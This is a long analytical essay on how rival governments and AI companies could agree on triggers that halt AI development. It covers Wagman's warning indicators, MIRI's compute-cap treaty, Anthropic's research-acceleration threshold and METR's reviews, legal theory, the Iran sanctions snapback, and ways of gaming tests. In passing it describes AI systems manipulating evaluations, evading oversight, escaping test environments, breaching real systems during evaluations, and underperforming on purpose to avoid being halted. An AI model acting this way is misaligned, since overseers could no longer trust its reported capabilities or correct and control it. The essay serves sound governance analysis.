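Three days after Amodei's September essay, Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposed a narrower bargain in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026). She had left a private meeting with AI developers believing that their fears were genuine, but thought it fair to ask whether a leader's call to slow down also served its competitive interests.

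Wagman argues that neither Washington nor Beijing can sensibly hold back unless it is confident that the other is doing so too. They are unlikely to agree on surveillance, censorship or military uses of AI. But neither would gain from losing control of systems that replicate themselves, speed up the development of their successors, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber harm. She therefore wants the two countries to negotiate "when to brake" and leave aside how fast AI should advance.

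She suggests several warning indicators:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do on their own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate evaluations
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing

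If agreed indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or pause before anyone reached it. Wagman's plan thus has the two parts a bare red line lacks. It also addresses the weakness the fifth Beijing line tried to cover, because a model's manipulating its tests would itself trigger a warning.

The plan has no numbers yet. The states would have to set thresholds for "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual", and agree on how to measure the speeds of the danger and the safeguards, which the main condition compares. Some indicators are also easier for a rival to observe than others. American officials might notice a very large new data centre in China from its size and power consumption. They could hardly tell from outside what share of a Chinese laboratory's research was done by AI systems, and Chinese officials would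 have the same difficulty with Anthropic or OpenAI. Wagman thinks Amodei's outside evaluators could do part of the technical work, but she points out that their presence inside a company would not by itself reassure a foreign rival. Since perfect verification is impossible, she would aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each side would rather comply.

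### A limit on computing power from the start

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt the advance towards superintelligence without requiring warning signs first. MIRI expects that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to carry out the halt, potentially for decades. Its limits depend on how many floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, a developer uses to train a model.

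| Operations used | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Ban |

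Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The treaty would put any larger cluster under monitoring. Some developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model with about three times as many operations, so the treaty would halt training on that scale as soon as it took effect. People could keep using existing models.

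Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A capability test needs at least a partly trained model, and by then the dangerous system may exist. A limit on training operations can be applied earlier, because a developer can estimate their number before training starts. They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, citing the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. No company would have to invoke the limit, so nobody's honesty would be in question.

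The weakness of the number is that it measures effort, while the danger lies in the result. Some large training runs would produce harmless models, and some small ones might produce dangerous models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes how hard it is to translate between thresholds at different levels, such as risk and capability, and the conversion from operations to danger also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that required 10²⁵ operations when the treaty was signed would after 2.1 years require

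10²⁵ / 3^2.1 ≈ 10²⁴,

and developers could then reach it legally. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the coalition would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year. A capability test would not have this problem, because it would fire at the same level of ability however the developer got there.

In response, the draft restricts research into more efficient training and lets the coalition's technical body change the limits. The body's director could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Each revision would therefore reopen the question of who gains, and by then the states could see the answer. They could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing at the outset to lower the limit by a fixed fraction every year, but a sudden advance could still overtake the schedule. By one estimate, the transformer,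 the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress at once.

The number also leaves more discretion than it first appears to. Either country's inspectors could refuse permission for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and an American inspector who turned down a Chinese developer would face an obvious charge of pretext. The technical body could also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This capability trigger has no stated threshold, and either government could veto the body's decisions. The conditions for ending the halt are also left open. One condition the drafters suggest is a research field with years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

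The treaty differs most from Wagman's plan in its timing. Because its halt begins immediately, both states would know when they signed who was ahead. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up America's technological lead, which Washington would find hard to overlook. Wagman's halt might come years later, when a different state could be ahead, so her plan leaves more of the uncertainty that premise 2 requires. But her plan also depends on warning signs that work. Scher and colleagues doubt that they would, and add that waiting lets chips spread to places where inspectors may not find them. If a dangerous model already exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues want to start at once for safety reasons, and someone who shares their fears could accept the suspicion this creates.

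### What governments have agreed

MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, outlines a gradual route to the treaty. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs. Finally, they would negotiate limits on training. Their diplomacy has reached part of the second stage.

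During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the press compared to a nuclear hotline. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Before the summit, officials had discussed giving each other early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In the announced wording, neither government promised to halt anything after an incident.

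It could still carry the evidence that a trigger needs. Washington would have good reason to believe a Chinese report that a Chinese model had escaped its test environment, but much less reason to believe the same report about an American model unless both sides had agreed on the test.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is a red line on how AI is used, and it extends a 2024 understanding that people, not AI, would control nuclear weapons.

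The statement has no condition for halting AI development, and a state could comply while training models as fast as it liked. That may be why the two leaders could agree on it. Bessent said it had nothing to do with their competition over AI. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how the rule would work. To enforce it, they would have to define a "major" action and find a way to check whether a person had really made the decision.

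Britain has proposed a broader agreement. Self's *Burnham* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

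The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Britain is a plausible host for negotiations over a trigger because it has less to gain than either from a halt that favours one of them. The proposed Compact does not yet contain a trigger. Incident reports and independent checks could show that a system was becoming dangerous, and a power to intervene would let people stop it, but the outline gives no threshold at which they must do so. Burnham's tipping point closely resembles the first Beijing red line and needs the same additions, a test that shows when self-improvement is near and a duty to stop when a model reaches that level.

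## Vague criteria and who interprets them

A criterion as vague as Burnham's "tipping point" threatens premise 3, the claim that agreed criteria settle later cases without much fresh judgment.

### Rules and standards

In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, because legislators set the limit before anyone drives. If they instead forbid driving at an "excessive" speed, they have written a standard, and a court must decide afterwards what was excessive on that road in that weather.

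Kaplow compared how much work rules and standards take. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to study the problem in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, because people have to guess what a court will decide and the court has to work out the answer in each case. Rules therefore suit common and similar acts, such as speeding, and standards suit rare and varied ones. If a rule takes 100 more units of work to draft and saves 5 each time someone applies it, the savings equal the extra drafting work after 20 uses.

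Kaplow's reasoning favors making a halt trigger a standard, since it may fire once or never, but he counted only the costs of drafting, legal advice and judging. Rivals who share a trigger also risk losing trust in each other if one of them seems to have bent the criteria. If a single disputed reading would do them 500 units of harm, the rule is worth drafting once the chance of such a dispute exceeds about 20 percent.

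Kaplow also argued that, contrary to the common view, rules need not be cruder than standards. A rule can contain as many exceptions as a court would recognise, provided its drafters can foresee them. Drafters of rules for AI often can't, so they face the trade-off between neutrality and information that Vermeule described.

Two wordings of a trigger for the same danger, AI that speeds up AI research, show the difference:

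- **Standard:** A developer stops training more capable models if AI has dramatically accelerated its research.
- **Rule:** A developer stops training more capable models if its best model's score on a named index rose at least twice as much in the past 12 months as in a named earlier year.

Under the standard, someone has to decide what counts as acceleration, how much evidence is enough, and whether expected acceleration counts. The rule settles all three, though perhaps badly, since a rising score might have nothing to do with AI doing research. It still leaves smaller questions open, such as whether unreleased models count. Anthropic's threshold for this danger is worded more precisely than the standard but less precisely than the rule.

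### What counts as doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
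2. It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

A footnote defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

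The company added this precision after a misunderstanding. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. It had meant the pace of progress, and it regarded the new wording as a minor clarification.

Whether Anthropic had already met the threshold probably depended on which of these readings applied. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 research employees, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower, but even half the reported figure would be a doubling of productivity.

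Doubling the progress of AI is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to do it. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. The two readings of "doubling" therefore differ about fivefold in what they require of AI.

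| Measure of AI's effect at Anthropic | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Researchers' own median estimate of their output, March 2026 | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Rate of progress in capabilities needed to meet the threshold | 2 times | Anthropic |

Anthropic warned that the first figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The company had good reasons to prefer a measure of progress, which is closer to the danger. But Anthropic was interpreting its own threshold, and it settled on a reading under which the threshold had not yet been met. Few rivals will care while the threshold binds only Anthropic. If a shared trigger had the same ambiguity, each signatory would want the reading that suited it.

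### How much evidence is enough

Even with the definition settled, someone has to measure the rate of progress. In February, Anthropic conceded that ruling out an earlier version of its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its risk report that month relied partly on a survey of employees. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR thought the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It added that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

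The next report, in August, produced a closer dispute. In the public version, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version, which METR could read, was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

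Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate. Anthropic's is natural for a company asking whether it has crossed a line at 2, and METR's is more useful to a reader who wants to know how dangerous the situation is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

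"Plausible" and "probably not" can both be right, and much depends on the standard of proof. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors in such estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 0.4 of the truth. With no other evidence, an estimate of 1.97 leaves a 47 percent chance that the true factor is 2 or more.

| Certainty required that the true factor is at least 2 | Estimate at which the trigger fires |
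|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.49 |
| 50 percent | 2.00 |
| 90 percent | 2.51 |

A signatory that wanted to avoid halting could accept a threshold of 2 but insist on 90 percent certainty that it had been crossed, in effect raising the threshold to 2.5. A signatory that wanted a rival to halt could ask for action on a 10 percent chance that it had been crossed. Neither would have to dispute any measurement. An agreement that sets a threshold without a standard of proof therefore leaves much of the threshold undecided.

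METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for its earlier reviews. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

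The estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. To prevent a dispute, the hypothetical rule above would therefore have had to name the models to include and the method of analysis, as well as the index. Otherwise, a company that wanted to keep working could defend 1.4 while a competitor defended 2.9, both using the same evaluator's work.

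Another dispute could arise over the baseline. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. But Anthropic's policy calls for a baseline without significant help from AI, and the company's code output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when its models started running code themselves. If AI was already contributing significantly by then, METR's comparison could understate the acceleration as the policy defines it.

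Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concluded from the public findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Readers could not easily judge which was right, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. Publishing all the evidence that AI is accelerating research would make a company's interpretation of its halt trigger easier to trust, but it might also increase the danger, because the evidence may include the methods a rival would need to accelerate its own research. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the disagreement.

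### Danger that has not yet arrived

On 10 November Anthropic declared in a revised prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner could find no separate statement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, it had said that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

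The two statements are compatible, because one was about a model and the other about a trend. The policy's words "observe or expect" allow for both. There is a good case for including expectations, because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time that progress appears in test results. In its prospectus, Anthropic first warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later added that this had already happened.

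But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than observations. Zinner notes that the filing did not specify the future models, how much acceleration the company expected from them, or when it expected it. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. If Anthropic had asked competitors to halt on this basis, they would have had to trust its judgment about systems that did not yet exist.

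Drafters of a shared trigger could keep most of the benefit by using an early-warning threshold like those IDAIS proposed. For example, they might require extra testing when an evaluator measures a factor of 1.5 and a halt at 2, so nobody would have to rely on a company's forecast.

Anthropic's declaration did not require a halt. The company's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, tests of how its models behave, and better attempts to break its own safeguards. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including misconduct by employees or AI systems. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but the company does not commit to following them alone. It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced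 AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases. That pause was not among the measures planned for this threshold.

An appendix does contain a conditional halt. If Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because the clause applies only when Anthropic is ahead, a rival could hardly call its use a pretext. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead and what counts as "highly capable", which it defines as crossing the research threshold. After 10 November it had declared the threshold met without saying that any existing model crossed it. The clause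 also covers imminent models, so whether it applied depended on how soon Anthropic expected to develop one and how far behind it believed its rivals were.

Making the announcement in a share prospectus invites further suspicion. By 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put the offering at 825 million shares for an estimated 70 to 78 dollars each, or about 58 to 64 billion dollars. A critic could argue that declaring rapid progress helps to sell shares. Another could argue that the company delayed the declaration as long as possible because it brings burdensome duties. Securities law gives some protection against both, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but they would struggle to prove what the company really expected.

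### Criteria imagined for 2020

Some people who want a pause think disputes like this show how companies keep reinterpreting danger as it approaches. They propose retroactive if-then commitments. A company would ask what conditions for stopping it would have set several years ago, and act as if it had committed to them then. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. On this view, AI companies should stop at least until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies put them in place. Supporters of this approach think a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop, even if it hasn't fully met a condition.

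The argument is right that criteria are weak when companies can reinterpret them. People get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, and each small step past an old warning sign seems to make the sign less important. Asking what someone in 2020 would have said about the behaviour is a useful check on this.

However, an imagined commitment offers little protection against a charge of pretext, because the person imagining it already knows which capabilities have appeared and who would lose from a halt. Someone could just as easily imagine a cautious drafter in 2020 who set much higher thresholds, and no document exists to decide between the two versions. Premise 2 requires the parties to fix the criteria before the gains are known, so a commitment written in 2026 does not meet it, even if it is given an earlier date.

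A person in 2020 could also have been wrong. Deceptive behaviour in a contrived test may reveal a serious fault in a model that is too weak to do much harm, and later research can legitimately change what a warning sign means. Counting ambiguous cases as dangerous is reasonable advice about risk, but it makes the trigger broader than its wording, and a rival who had signed the original wording could fairly object. The condition for ending the pause is also vague, because safety researchers disagree about a great deal and nobody has said which of them would have to agree.

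Critics would do better to use commitments that companies actually made. The published versions of their policies are dated, so anyone can compare what a company promised with what it later did. They also show that whoever interprets a policy may be able to replace it instead. Two weeks after Anthropic admitted how subjective its assessment had become, it replaced its policy with a comprehensive rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

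### A contract that depended on a definition

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, but the limit on those rights depended on a vague term. The rights excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI.

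This definition is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and the party that stood to gain also interpreted it. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the wages people earn. A system might also outperform people at the work but remain too expensive or unreliable to replace them. If the board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have had good reason to suspect that OpenAI wanted to escape the contract, even if the board sincerely believed what it said.

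The companies tried to make the condition more exact. In December 2024 The Information reported that they had agreed to a financial test, which OpenAI would meet when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are much easier to measure than general intelligence, but a modest system might earn that much from a popular product, while a far more capable one might earn nothing because its developer had not released it. The test also left room for judgment, since someone had to decide what a system *could* earn before it had earned it.

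In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on the panel's decision by extending Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not explain who would choose the experts or what definition they would use, so the companies had only partly solved the problem of a self-interested judge.

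OpenAI and Microsoft then removed most of the panel's remaining importance. Under an amendment announced in April 2026, the payments run until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI's technology makes, up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Two well-advised companies that wanted to keep working together had tried a definition, a financial measure and a panel, and in the end they preferred dates, whose arrival nobody can dispute. The parties to a halt trigger can't rely on dates alone, because a date has no connection with danger, but they can use dates for everything that doesn't depend on it, such as how long a judge may take.

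### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The most demanding test of premise 3 comes from diplomacy. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In return, the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions. The Western governments feared that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators therefore reversed the effect of the veto in the automatic response that Patell and Guest cite as a precedent, known as the snapback:

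1. A participant in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council has not adopted the resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions return.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution. The mechanism would expire on 18 October 2025 if unused. Rivals had negotiated the text together, Russia and China had voted for it, and it named the participants, set a deadline and specified an automatic result. It was a much more complete trigger than any AI companies have agreed on.

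In August 2020, two years after President Donald Trump had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear agreement, the United States notified the UN Security Council that it was triggering the return of sanctions. American officials pointed out that the Council's resolution named the United States as a participant and had no provision for removing it. Russia, China and Iran replied that a state could not leave an agreement and keep the right to enforce it. Britain, France and Germany also denied that the notification had any legal effect, and 13 of the Council's 15 members objected. The Council's presidents declined to act on it. Washington announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but hardly any other government treated them as in force, and the next administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

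The disputed passage listed by name the states that could invoke the trigger, which is about as close to a pure rule as drafters can get. But it did not specify whether a listed state remained a participant after abandoning the agreement. The negotiators had not foreseen that one of these states would leave and then try to invoke the trigger.

Britain, France and Germany made the second attempt on 28 August 2025. None of them had left the agreement, and the evidence of a breach was strong. The agreement had limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, and international inspectors estimated that it had over 400 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade. The Europeans offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for this stockpile and resumed talks. On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep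 the sanctions lifted, and nine votes were needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also received four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Russia, China and Iran rejected this attempt too. They argued that the three European states had broken their own promises by failing to deliver the economic benefits due to Iran, and had not properly completed the agreement's dispute procedure. Iran had long maintained that its extra enrichment was a permitted response to the American withdrawal. The Europeans answered that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020 and given Iran years to comply. On 18 October Russia, China and Iran declared that the Council's resolution had expired, and with it the basis for the sanctions.

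| Question | What the 2015 text settled | What governments still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Who may invoke it? | Participants, listed by name | Whether a state that had left was still one |
| What counts as a breach? | Numerical limits on enrichment, and "significant non-performance" | Whether earlier breaches by others excused Iran's |
| What must happen first? | A dispute procedure with time limits | Whether the Europeans had completed it |
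| How long does the Council have? | 30 days | Very little |
| What happens if it can't agree? | Sanctions return | Whether a valid notification had started the process |

The governments argued mainly about excuses and about who was entitled to complain, which the text treated more briefly than the numbers. They argued little about the numbers themselves, and Iran did not claim to have stayed below 300 kilograms. Rivals who draft an AI trigger are likely to concentrate on the test of the model, but Iran's case suggests that they should give as much attention to the terms around it. They need to decide whether a company that has left or broken the agreement can still invoke the trigger, and whether one signatory's breach excuses another's.

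Russia and China had political and economic ties with Iran, which clearly influenced their objections. The text could not make them neutral, but it did affect how many others agreed with them. In 2020, when the invoking party had a weak claim under the text, even its closest allies refused to support it. In 2025, when the claim was stronger, only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the European Union restored its own. The advance agreement thus helped third parties distinguish a doubtful use of the trigger from a more defensible one, though it did not persuade the governments that stood to lose.

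### Choosing the judge

Someone has to interpret a trigger, since no drafter can foresee every case. The simplest remedy is to name an evaluator in the agreement. Anthropic's arrangements show what the evaluator needs. Its policy has a designated employee make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and leaves final decisions about risk assessments to that employee and the chief executive. External reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the individuals doing the work must have no close personal relationships there. An independent trust must approve the reviewer.

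An outside reviewer's right to publish matters as much as its independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, though it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR could at least reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they affected METR's conclusions. METR criticised both the February and August reports, which is good evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. A competitor might still doubt METR's independence, as Sacks does, and refuse to let it judge a shared trigger.

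Agreed measurements would leave an evaluator less to decide. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators would check the figures. If rivals adopted such measurements, they could agree in advance how to calculate them and avoid an argument over 1.4 and 2.9. They would still need protection against companies that deliberately distort the figures.

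A joint panel spreads the decision among the rivals, but how they appoint it matters a great deal. Suppose that three experts decide by majority whether a model has met a criterion, and that each is independently right 80 percent of the time. The majority is then right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90 percent

of cases. If instead each side of a dispute appoints one member who always supports it, those two votes cancel out. The third member decides alone, and the panel is right only 80 percent of the time. Rivals would then argue about the third member, as they would have argued about a single judge. The Iran agreement provided for a board of this kind, with one member from each side and an independent third, but its opinion did not bind anyone.

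Rivals can also paralyse a panel by refusing to appoint its members. The World Trade Organization appointed members for fixed terms to a standing body that heard appeals in trade disputes. The United States thought the body had exceeded its powers and blocked new appointments. In December 2019 the body was left with too few members to hear a case, but governments that lost a dispute could still appeal to it. An agreement on halts therefore needs a way to fill vacancies without every signatory's consent.

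Deadlines prevent delay only if something happens when they expire, and that default outcome decides who benefits from a deadlock. A developer gains by prolonging a dispute if work continues until a panel agrees to stop it, while a competitor gains by starting a dispute if work stops until the panel agrees to let it resume. The snapback favoured the accuser because its designers feared obstruction more than false accusations. If the same rule were applied unchanged to AI, a rival could halt a company's work just by making an accusation.

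The parties could instead tie the default to a measurement. A positive result from the agreed test would start a halt of, say, 30 days, which would then end unless the panel voted to extend it. An accusation without a test result would oblige the evaluator to run the test within a fixed time, and work would continue until the test was finished. Neither side would gain much from delay before the test. But the panel's members would have a great deal of power afterwards, because a developer who wanted the halt to end would need only enough of them to withhold their votes.

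The signatories could limit that power by agreeing on a long list of acceptable experts when they sign, then drawing the panel by lot when a case arises. Each company could strike a fixed number of names from the list beforehand. A rival that later criticized the panel would be criticizing people it had the chance to reject. It could still object that few experts are free of ties to the leading companies.

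## Ways to game a trigger

Even a fair panel depends on the test results it receives. Premise 4 is that observers can trust those results, but companies have reasons to tamper with them. A developer may want to keep a trigger from firing on its own model, and a competitor may want that trigger to fire.

### Hiding a danger and inventing one

| Aim | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the trigger from firing | Test weakly | Give the model one attempt at a task when an attacker would give it fifty |
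| Keep the trigger from firing | Stay just below a number | End a training run shortly before it reaches a computing limit |
| Keep the trigger from firing | Redefine the measure | Replace "helps an expert" with "does an expert's job" |
| Keep the trigger from firing | Delay a result | Finish the tests after the model's release |
| Make it fire on a rival | Report selectively | Test a rival's model 20 times and publish the two worst results |
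| Make it fire on a rival | Exaggerate an incident | Describe a harmless fault as an escape |
| Make it fire on a rival | Lobby for a convenient measure | Ask for a computing limit when the rival trains the largest models |

Making a trigger fire on a rival is a pretext in the strict sense, because the stated danger hides a commercial aim. Hiding a bad result isn't a pretext for a halt, since the developer isn't calling for one, but it also undermines trust in the rule. A company that believes its rivals test weakly will expect to face most of the halts, which gives it a reason to test weakly too.

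If a trigger counts disclosed incidents, a company can avoid it without lying by not looking for incidents or not reporting them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said it had found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. If Anthropic had not looked for these breaches or had kept quiet about them, only OpenAI would have met such a trigger. The trigger would mainly burden the companies that search hardest and report most openly.

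The AI system can also distort a result. A model that expects people to halt it if it turns out to be highly capable has reason to appear less capable, whatever its aims. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves this for a simple game.

### What tampering does to the evidence

In the earlier probability model, a positive result from a trusted test raised the probability of danger from 10 to 67 percent. Now suppose that the company reporting the result is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic, and that an opportunistic company can turn 30 percent of negative results positive, perhaps by repeating the test until it gets a positive result.

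If the danger is real, an honest company gets a positive result 90 percent of the time. An opportunist gets one in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 93 percent of cases, so the average is 91.5 percent. If there is no danger, the honest company gets a positive result 5 percent of the time and the opportunist 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 33.5 percent, an average of 19.25 percent. A correct positive result therefore has probability 0.1 × 0.915 = 0.0915, and a false one 0.9 × 0.1925 = 0.17325. The probability of danger after a positive result is

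0.0915 / (0.0915 + 0.17325) = 0.0915 / 0.26475 ≈ 35 percent.

| Share of negative results an opportunist can turn positive | Probability of danger after a positive result |
|---|---|
| None | 67 percent |
| 10 percent | 51 percent |
| 30 percent | 35 percent |
| All | 17 percent |

The rivals' criterion is the same in every row. They may have agreed on it years earlier, without knowing whom it would favour, and the result would still lose half its value if an interested company could alter 30 percent of the negatives. Secure measurement therefore matters as much as early agreement. Rivals who negotiate the wording for a year and then let each company run its own tests are only partly protected.

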